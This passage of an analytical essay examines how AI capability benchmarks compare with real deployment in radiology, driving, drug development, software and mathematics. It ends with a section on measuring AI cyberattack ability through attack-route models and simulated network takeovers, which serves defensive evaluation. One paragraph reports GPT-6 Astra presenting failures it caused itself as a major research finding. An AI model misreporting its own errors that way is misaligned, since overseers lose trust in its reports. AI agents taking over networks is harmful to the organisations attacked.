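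That result applies to the tools of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. In a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved ten of the original participants 18% of their time, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. It estimated a 4% saving for the new recruits, with an interval that also included zero.

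METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

Withholding a single task of that size can greatly lower the measured saving. If a developer submits nine 5-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, adding the 20-hour task that AI reduces to 2 hours would raise the measured saving from 5% to 31%.

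Surveys avoid the refusals, but people may again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. March 2025 falls within the period of the trial in which developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The value of people's work can also rise without tasks getting faster, if they do useful work they would otherwise have skipped. AI has probably gone from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up, but these studies can't establish by how much.

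### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month as GDPval, tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, and the best agent delivered acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. The contrast with near-expert results on professional tasks has three plausible explanations. AI may have a weak component that ruins otherwise good work, in which case failures should cluster around particular skills. The graders of finished work may ask for more, and if so, the same work should get different scores from different graders. Or AI's performance on finished work may lag behind its performance on tasks until newer models catch up, and the gap would then shrink with each new generation.

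The index contains 240 projects in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project passes only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in the latest results, GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered the results in July, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The number of projects passed by the best agent has risen from 6 to 38.

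Many of the failures look good at first. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models' attempts, but it had crude rounded prongs that no professional would deliver. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it supplied was malformed and didn't match the picture.

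AI's success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased, which contradicts the time horizon's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. A skilled person can transcribe music or playtest a game quickly, but models still could not do either. They did finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours. This is good evidence that weak component skills limit what AI can do. A forecaster predicting whether AI can do one of these projects should consider the skills it requires before its length.

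Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar pattern in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which graded models on Epoch AI's own work by the standards it applies to staff. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every task failed because a colleague would have had to reject or revise the work. This result fits Kremer's O-ring model. If a task has ten independent requirements and AI has a 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. To complete half the tasks, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement.

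The requirements were not independent, however. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the number of tokens (units of text) that the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models, a mistake that good code and charts can't make up for.

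Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and the staff have partly automated it. Removing it is sensible in a test meant to find what AI can't do, but it hides progress, much as METR's developers did when they held back the tasks AI was best at. A fixed list would have shown this task going from failure to routine use.

### What graders ask for

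The cleanest test of the grader explanation is to have two graders judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, accepts an AI's fix to a program if it passes automated tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, review 296 of these fixes and 47 fixes by humans, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had already merged all of them.

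METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some objections concerned style, but others were that a fix broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review.

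Replacing human graders with an automated judge more than doubled two AI models' scores on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety had tuned the judge to match human decisions on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly. But to judge a 3D model properly, a grader has to open the file in the right program and inspect it, and AI agents are still poor at using such programs. An AI grader can therefore miss a weak component in the AI that did the work.

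FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to build maintainers' standards into an automated test. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and marked some requirements as "blockers", meaning they would not merge a change that failed one (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails any blocker scores zero, however good the rest of it is. The published score is an average over five runs (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

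One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the old error output. The program behaves correctly now, but if someone later changed where warnings go, the message would split in two. A test of current behaviour can't detect this flaw, but it gives a maintainer good reason to reject the code.

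Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers than the old version, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions. The table shows five of them, with an estimate of what each would have scored if the extra blockers were the only change. The estimate treats the old score as the chance of clearing all the blockers and raises that score to the power 1.43.

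| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Estimate from extra blockers alone | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 42% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 41% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 34% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 37% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 31% | 17.7% |

The estimate is rough because the tasks differ and blockers are not independent, but a longer list of requirements could account for the whole drop in the top two models' scores. The other three models' scores fell much further, so the larger tasks seem to have exposed weaknesses that the old version missed. Stricter grading lowers every model's score, but it can't by itself explain why the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28.

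In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

### Ten attempts at the same task

Average scores can also hide inconsistency. An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks might always succeed on the same half, or it might have a 50% chance of success on every task.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) repeats each task ten times to separate tasks the agent always fails from those it completes only sometimes. The agent, which ran GPT-5 and operated a computer through its screen, succeeded all ten times on about 36% of tasks, some of the time on about 42%, and never on about 22%. The paper attributes the variation to randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's approach. Clearer instructions would help with ambiguity even if the model didn't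 improve.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, defines three forms of consistency. Outcome consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. Trajectory consistency is whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor checking that it followed the rules. Resource consistency is whether time and cost stay stable enough to budget for.

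Outcome consistency doesn't have to rise with capability. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, two attempts give the same result with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. At a 50% success rate, two attempts agree only half the time, and at 90% they agree 82% of the time. However, when the success rate is already high, small gains in accuracy matter a lot if many successes are needed in a row, as in Kremer's model.

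It is hard to say whether consistency has risen as fast as capability. METR's time horizons at 80% success have grown about as quickly as those at 50%, which is encouraging, but they don't measure consistency directly. A model can reach 80% by always succeeding on four-fifths of the tasks or by succeeding four times in five on each. Scores from single runs have the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long. This is clear progress in capability and speed, but a business would also need to know whether Astra fails on the same tasks every time.

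### Does finished work follow general capability?

If AI's progress on finished work only lags behind its general capability, a general capability index should predict that progress. Three models have both Epoch Capabilities Index scores, reported by Lee, and scores on two coding benchmarks, reported in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Model | ECI | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
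| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 53.3% | 74.1% |

FrontierCode ranks the three models in the same order as the general index. Lee's separate index for software engineering puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, so here the general index better predicted the ranking on mergeable code. But a random ranking of three models would match the general index one time in six, and DeepSWE puts Fable 5.1 last.

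Cognition made its own model, SWE-2, by training Kimi K3 further for coding. SWE-2 came within about three points of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 but was 19 points behind it on version 2.0. A forecaster who judged SWE-2 by the older test would have badly overestimated how well it would do on larger pieces of work.

METR found weak evidence that models' finished work improves more slowly than their automated scores. Across five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the share of work that maintainers accepted rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than automated scores did. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

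The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen much faster, growing sixfold in about nine months. On an S-shaped curve like the one Epoch AI fits to benchmarks, that pace would take it from 15.8% to 50% around March 2027. But some of the rise came from giving the models better tools. In the newer runs, agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and an AI critic that sent poor work back for revision. If such tools account for half of the movement along the curve and don't improve further, the date becomes autumn 2027. Both dates assume that the remaining projects need skills that are already improving, but transcribing music and playtesting games may not be among those skills.

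## What happened in five domains where AI was deployed

A deployed AI system has to keep working among patients, other drivers, regulators and old software, whereas an experiment ends when a grader accepts or rejects the work. Deployment therefore depends on components that no benchmark includes. In radiology, driving, drug development, software and mathematics, people based early forecasts on what AI could do or seemed about to do. By late 2026, enough had happened in each domain to see what those forecasts had left out.

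### Radiology ten years after Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though according to The New Republic he also said it might take ten.

The ten years ended in 2026. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

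Gans, an economist who co-wrote *O-Ring Automation* and was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. Part of the prediction came true almost at once. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

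Mousa gives two reasons for the gap. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, and they spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. If AI made reading images instantaneous and changed nothing else, a radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56 times, as many patients. Growth in demand of 4.5% a year would absorb that increase in ten years. If AI doubled reading speed instead, a radiologist could handle 22% more patients.

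Some AI tools save radiologists a lot of time. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop one that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But she still has other duties, and an ageing population needs more scans.

Mousa reports that radiologists' average salary rose 48% between 2015 and 2025. American consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so real pay rose by only about 9%. This rules out a collapse in demand, but it doesn't suggest that AI has made radiologists much more valuable.

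Rules may now be the main obstacle to AI doing some routine radiology work. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace a great many radiologists, and hospital leaders who agree with him point to screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* replies that replacement would shift the risk to patients. Katz may be right about screening, where one reader looks at similar images all day. Changing the rules would do much less to help AI take over the work radiologists do away from images, which takes up 64% of their time.

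Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he had the direction right, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. He forecast one part of the job fairly well but treated it as the whole job, a mistake similar to leaving the fifth task off the law office's list in the opening section.

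### Driverless cars on streets and freeways

In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. By late 2026 Waymo ran a large commercial service, but few American teenagers could rely on it instead of learning to drive.

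Later forecasts extrapolated Waymo's growth. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* predicted that they would probably reach a million by early 2026, and two more doublings would have brought them there in February. But in November 2026 Waymo was giving a little over half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At the old pace it would have been giving about 3.6 million. Expanding to a new city requires more cars, depots, local testing and often a permit, which better driving software doesn't provide.

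The cars themselves drive well. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. Its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered roughly 50 million miles and found 68% fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

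The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Waymo finds its cars' largest advantage there, with 90% fewer injury crashes, while the institute finds their smallest, with a 35% lower crash rate (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). The size of the advantage appears to depend considerably on which crashes researchers count and which human drivers they use for comparison.

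Waymo suffered a setback in November 2026 despite its safety record and growth. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and one of the defects had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

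Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. The human benchmark in its safety comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers there. Even a good average might not have changed the department's decision, because the department acted on repeated failures in one kind of situation. A regulator may withdraw a permit because of how the cars perform in the worst conditions, which an average crash rate can hide. Forecasters who extrapolate from average safety can correctly predict how safe the cars will be but still misjudge when they will be allowed on a given road.

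Waymo has overcome this kind of obstacle on city streets. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes that the order left Waymo free to use surface streets. Reaching that point took years of work specific to driving, including sensors, simulation and testing in one city after another. Better chatbots would not have replaced this work, though Waymo probably benefited from general advances in machine learning.

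The service is still small. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they cover Waymo's total driverless mileage in about 45 minutes.

### A quickly designed drug in slow trials

Amodei's forecast of rapid progress in biology isn't due yet, because the period it covers begins only when "powerful AI" exists. One drug already shows which parts of drug development AI has shortened.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in lung scarring and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company selected the molecule, now called rentosertib, in February 2021, about 18 months after starting. Companies often need three to six years for the same work.

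The rest of the process has moved at a more ordinary pace. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The results were promising, but each group had only about 18 patients.

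On 9 September 2026 Insilico treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approving a drug. The company called it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken 10 to 11 years. Even if AI had designed the molecule overnight, the process would have been only about a seventh shorter.

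AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI passed Phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40% passed Phase 2, close to the usual rate, although few molecules had reached that stage. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which good design can improve. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on understanding the disease.

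In his essay, Amodei answers the objection about slow trials by arguing that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need a lot of patients to detect a benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients, and its maker can recruit them much faster.

That is a strong argument for some diseases. It is weaker for lung scarring, where trials usually follow patients for about a year to see whether the drug slows their decline. Regulators could accept earlier signs of benefit or let trial phases overlap, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines, but those would be decisions about acceptable risk. AI might supply better evidence for those decisions, but it can't speed up the year of observation itself.

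### Writing code and accepting it

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By that October he said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with.

Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in public software projects. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American contributors submitted at the end of 2024. But AI use at that level was associated with an increase of only a few per cent in the number of changes programmers contributed.

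AI can write 30% of a firm's code and raise output by only a few per cent because writing code is only part of a developer's work. Suppose it takes a quarter of a developer's time, and deciding what to build, reading old code, reviewing, testing and fixing take the rest. AI that wrote every line instantly would raise output by a third. If it wrote 30% of the lines instantly, output would rise by about 8%, and by less if someone had to check them. The share of code written by AI can therefore approach 100% without a large change in how much useful software a firm delivers.

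Review becomes a bottleneck because AI makes new code easy to produce, but a person is still responsible for merging it. If maintainers reject about half of AI's fixes, as in METR's experiment, they have to read about two proposed changes for each one they accept. If AI triples the number of proposals, they have three times as much to read unless they trust a tool to sort them.

Integration is harder to measure. Google's annual survey of software teams, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), found that 90% of respondents used AI at work. Teams that used it more also delivered software faster, but their releases were less stable. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, because teams under pressure to release quickly may also be more likely to use AI. But the results are consistent with teams producing more code than their systems and procedures can handle.

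AI also adds to maintenance work. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, AI is credited with finding most of the extra security flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs for moving and securing data online. In Firefox and Microsoft's products, it is credited with finding only a small share of the extra flaws. Finding a flaw is useful, but a maintainer then has to confirm it, fix it without breaking anything else, and persuade users to install the new version.

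General progress in AI seems to be easing these bottlenecks more than those in medicine or driving. AI can review code, write tests and repair flaws, and newer models are better at all three. A small firm can change its review process in a week, without a clinical trial or a permit. Forecasters therefore have more reason to expect the lag between capability and effect to keep shrinking in software than in the other domains, at least for new products. Banks and hospitals with decades-old systems may take much longer.

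### Mathematics without laboratories or licences

In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a fair baseline for what AI could do. He thought AI's mathematical abilities might stay uneven for a long time. Erdil had made a more aggressive forecast in 2025, when he argued that science was highly exposed to AI.

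Progress was faster than Litt's view implied. In May OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture open since 1946. At the start of August it released ten results from an internal version of its next model. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

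The October release was far larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported solving special cases of another 27%. The typical result used about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. One of the largest results, which took far more computing, proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a wide strip where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. The Riemann hypothesis itself was resolved the next month.

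djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Nor was AI simply searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

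This way of counting matters because a problem's listed status can be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. Outdated entries are much less likely among the hundred problems that mathematicians discuss most.

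Mathematics has few of the obstacles that slowed AI elsewhere. A proof requires no patients, roads, factories or permits. The problems, and often the best earlier attempts, were already written down. Anyone can publish a proof without approval from an employer or regulator. AI developers could therefore improve most components of the work directly.

The remaining difficulty was reliability, and proof checkers removed much of it. In Lean, a proof checker, every step of a proof has to follow by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms or results that Lean has already accepted. A small core program, the kernel, rejects the proof if any step fails, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

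A long proof resembles Kremer's O-ring model, because one false step can ruin it. But with a checker, AI can fail repeatedly at no cost except computing time. If it has a chance *q* of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each attempt has a success probability of *q* = 0.1, twenty independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's model solved, at least in part, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, and the failures harmed nobody. A driverless car with a 9% success rate would be useless, because it can't try the same junction twenty times and keep the best result.

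A checker moves the domain towards the maximum end of the generalized mean. When *p* rises above 1, high scores count for more than low ones, and as *p* goes to infinity the mean approaches the maximum. If someone can easily recognise the best attempt, only that attempt matters. This explains much of the difference between mathematics and the law office, and does so better than the claim that mathematics is easy for AI.

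Lean can't confirm that the theorem it checked is the one people wanted, so a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement. That was simple for the result on the zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. It can take much longer in fields whose concepts nobody has yet translated into Lean. Of the October results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

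Both general and specialised work removed the old bottleneck. The model was OpenAI's next general system, not one built only for proofs. But AI would have had much less to work with if volunteers hadn't spent years building Lean's library of definitions and theorems.

### Understanding and credit

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' pursuit of famous problems was harming the field. They accept that AI can solve major problems (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*), but they object to treating solutions as the goal. They call solutions "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

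The proxy used to work because whoever solved a famous problem usually had to invent a method and could explain it to others. When AI writes hundreds of papers at once, there may be no such person. Aaronson sees the potential value of the October ideas as another reason to keep human understanding central, unless mathematicians are content to let AI understand and apply those ideas too.

People can sometimes absorb an AI system's ideas quickly. A week after OpenAI's counterexample in May, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. But experts were focusing on a single proof, so the case is weak evidence of how long they would need to absorb hundreds.

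Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully understand. Mathematicians interpret such work together, and they could do the same for AI's proofs. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody will understand those proofs, but it leaves open how many mathematicians will have time to work through them. Refereeing is already under strain. The series that includes Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, starts from the observation that papers have become easy to produce but still take a lot of work to referee.

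Credit is scarce for a different reason. Once AI has solved a famous problem, no young mathematician can build a career on being the first to solve it. djbinder contrasts this with professional Go, where players can keep competing with each other however good computers become. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to hire less on publications and who proved a result first, and more on talks, discussion and mentoring.

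Even deciding who solved a problem can be hard. Epoch AI counts a problem on its list of open problems as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas. It left out one solution because an author said nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning.

In response to these concerns, students at the California Institute of Technology changed their plans for a 40-hour contest to solve open problems with AI. About 2,000 people had signed a letter against the contest, and another 2,000 had applied to compete or judge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the two sides agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate was a theorem whose proof runs to more than 250 pages and fills an entire journal issue from 1963. A shorter proof could help people understand why the theorem is true.

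### How far five cases can be trusted

These domains are not a random sample, since they are well known partly because the forecasts failed badly or the results were extraordinary. Errors in medicine and driving can also kill people, which makes slow adoption more likely. Translation, illustration and customer support have fewer legal barriers, and forecasts based on capability would probably look more accurate in a set of cases from those fields.

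The slowest component is also easier to identify afterwards. Mousa observes that radiology has digital images, clear benchmarks and repeatable tasks. If radiologist employment had collapsed, analysts would now cite those features to explain why the collapse was inevitable. Even now, they can attribute the absence of a collapse to AI's poor performance in new hospitals, the rest of the radiologist's job, or regulation.

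Future evidence could distinguish these explanations. If rules are the main obstacle, hospitals that let AI read screening scans alone should soon need many fewer radiologists for screening. If radiologists' work other than reading images matters more, their total employment should change little. California may let Waymo return to freeways once its cars handle construction zones. If ridership still grows slowly after that, the bottleneck is more likely to be cars, depots and permits elsewhere.

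Whether AI has transformed a domain also depends on what "transformed" means. Driverless cars are an everyday service in parts of San Francisco but a negligible share of American traffic. AI has transformed mathematics if the field's output is solved problems, but much less clearly if its output is human understanding. Almost any forecaster can look right if the forecast uses one definition and the outcome is judged by another.

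The table therefore gives the original forecast and a measurable result for each domain. Its last two columns contain judgements, and the evidence for them is weakest in radiology and software.

| Domain | Early forecast | Position by late 2026 | Slowest component | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists in 5–10 years, so stop training them | More than 700 cleared models by 2025; employment projected to grow 5% by 2034 | Work other than reading images; rules for some screening | Nothing yet |
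| Driving | Urmson, 2015: his son should not need a licence in 2019–20 | Over 500,000 rides a week; 82% fewer injury crashes; no freeway rides | Unusual road situations; city-by-city expansion | Mostly separate effort on city streets; nothing yet on freeways |
| Drug development | Amodei, 2024: 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years, once powerful AI exists | Rentosertib in Phase 3, with approval 3–4 years away at best | Clinical trials | Nothing yet |
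| Software | Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | Best model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Review, integration and maintenance | General progress, in part |
| Mathematics | Erdil, 2025: science is more exposed to AI than studies suggested | 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems resolved in six months | Finding and checking proofs; now understanding and credit | General progress, plus separate work on Lean, for proofs; nothing yet for understanding and credit |

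## Tests of hacking ability and attacks in the world

A hacker can usually choose among several routes into a network and has to complete every step of only one, so a single blocked step doesn't end the attack. A drug company has less choice, because it has to pass every phase of its trials and can't swap one for something easier.

### The best of several weakest links

Suppose three routes lead into a company's network, each with three steps. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, equal to the strongest defence that an AI system can overcome there. A route is only as good as its lowest score, and the attacker takes the route whose lowest score is highest:

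$$A = \max_{r}\;\min_{s}\; x_{rs}$$

Here *x_rs* is the score at step *s* of route *r*, and *A* is the strongest network that the AI can break into.

| Route | Step scores | Average | Lowest score | Chance of success, one try per step | Chance of success, ten tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 14% | 89% |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 18% | 99.9% |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 24% | 97% |

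Route B works against stronger defences than the other routes do, although it has the lowest average and route C has the highest. If every step had defences of strength 0.4, only route B would work.

Under this rule, attacks could stay at the same level for a long time while AI steadily improves at a missing skill, then increase quickly. Raising C's weak step from 0.3 to 0.5 adds nothing, because B is already that good, but raising it further to 0.9 lifts the overall result to 0.9.

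The last two columns treat the scores as independent chances of success, as in Kremer's O-ring model. With one try per step, C is the best route. With ten tries, the routes rank in the same order as they do by lowest score, and even A usually works. Like mathematicians with a proof checker, hackers can often tell at once whether a step has worked. But a failed attempt can alert the defender, so good detection limits the number of tries.

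Both parts of the rule have names in the economics of public goods. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount, as when neighbours each build one section of a sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it. A hacker faces the weakest-link rule within a route and the best-shot rule across routes. The rules are reversed for the defender, because one strong barrier closes a route but the company has to close every route.

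Jones warns that a victim's weak links may speed up AI's risks. An attacker's own weak links are less of an obstacle when there are many routes to choose from. If each of 100 independent routes has a 1% chance of being open, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

### Which stages cost the most

To apply this rule, a forecaster needs to know which steps hold attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to identify them.

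They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided each attack into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing data or doing damage. Using records of past breaches and experts' estimates, they identified the stages that demand the most time, money or skill, and then tested AI on those.

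Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI will make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 pays for finding a flaw in the target's software. If AI cuts the cost of that stage to $8,000, the whole attack costs $28,000, and targets worth between $28,000 and $100,000 become profitable. If AI instead makes every other stage free, the attack still costs $80,000. They propose tracking such changes the way statisticians track inflation, by regularly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks.

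Early in 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only 6% of the time at exploiting software flaws, one of the hardest stages of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

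The model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, which probably made it look weaker than it was. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that raising the limit on how much computing AI agents can use changes both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tests whole attacks by giving an AI agent a simulated company network to take over. The first widely reported success came on The Last Ones, a network of about 20 machines. A takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

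| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
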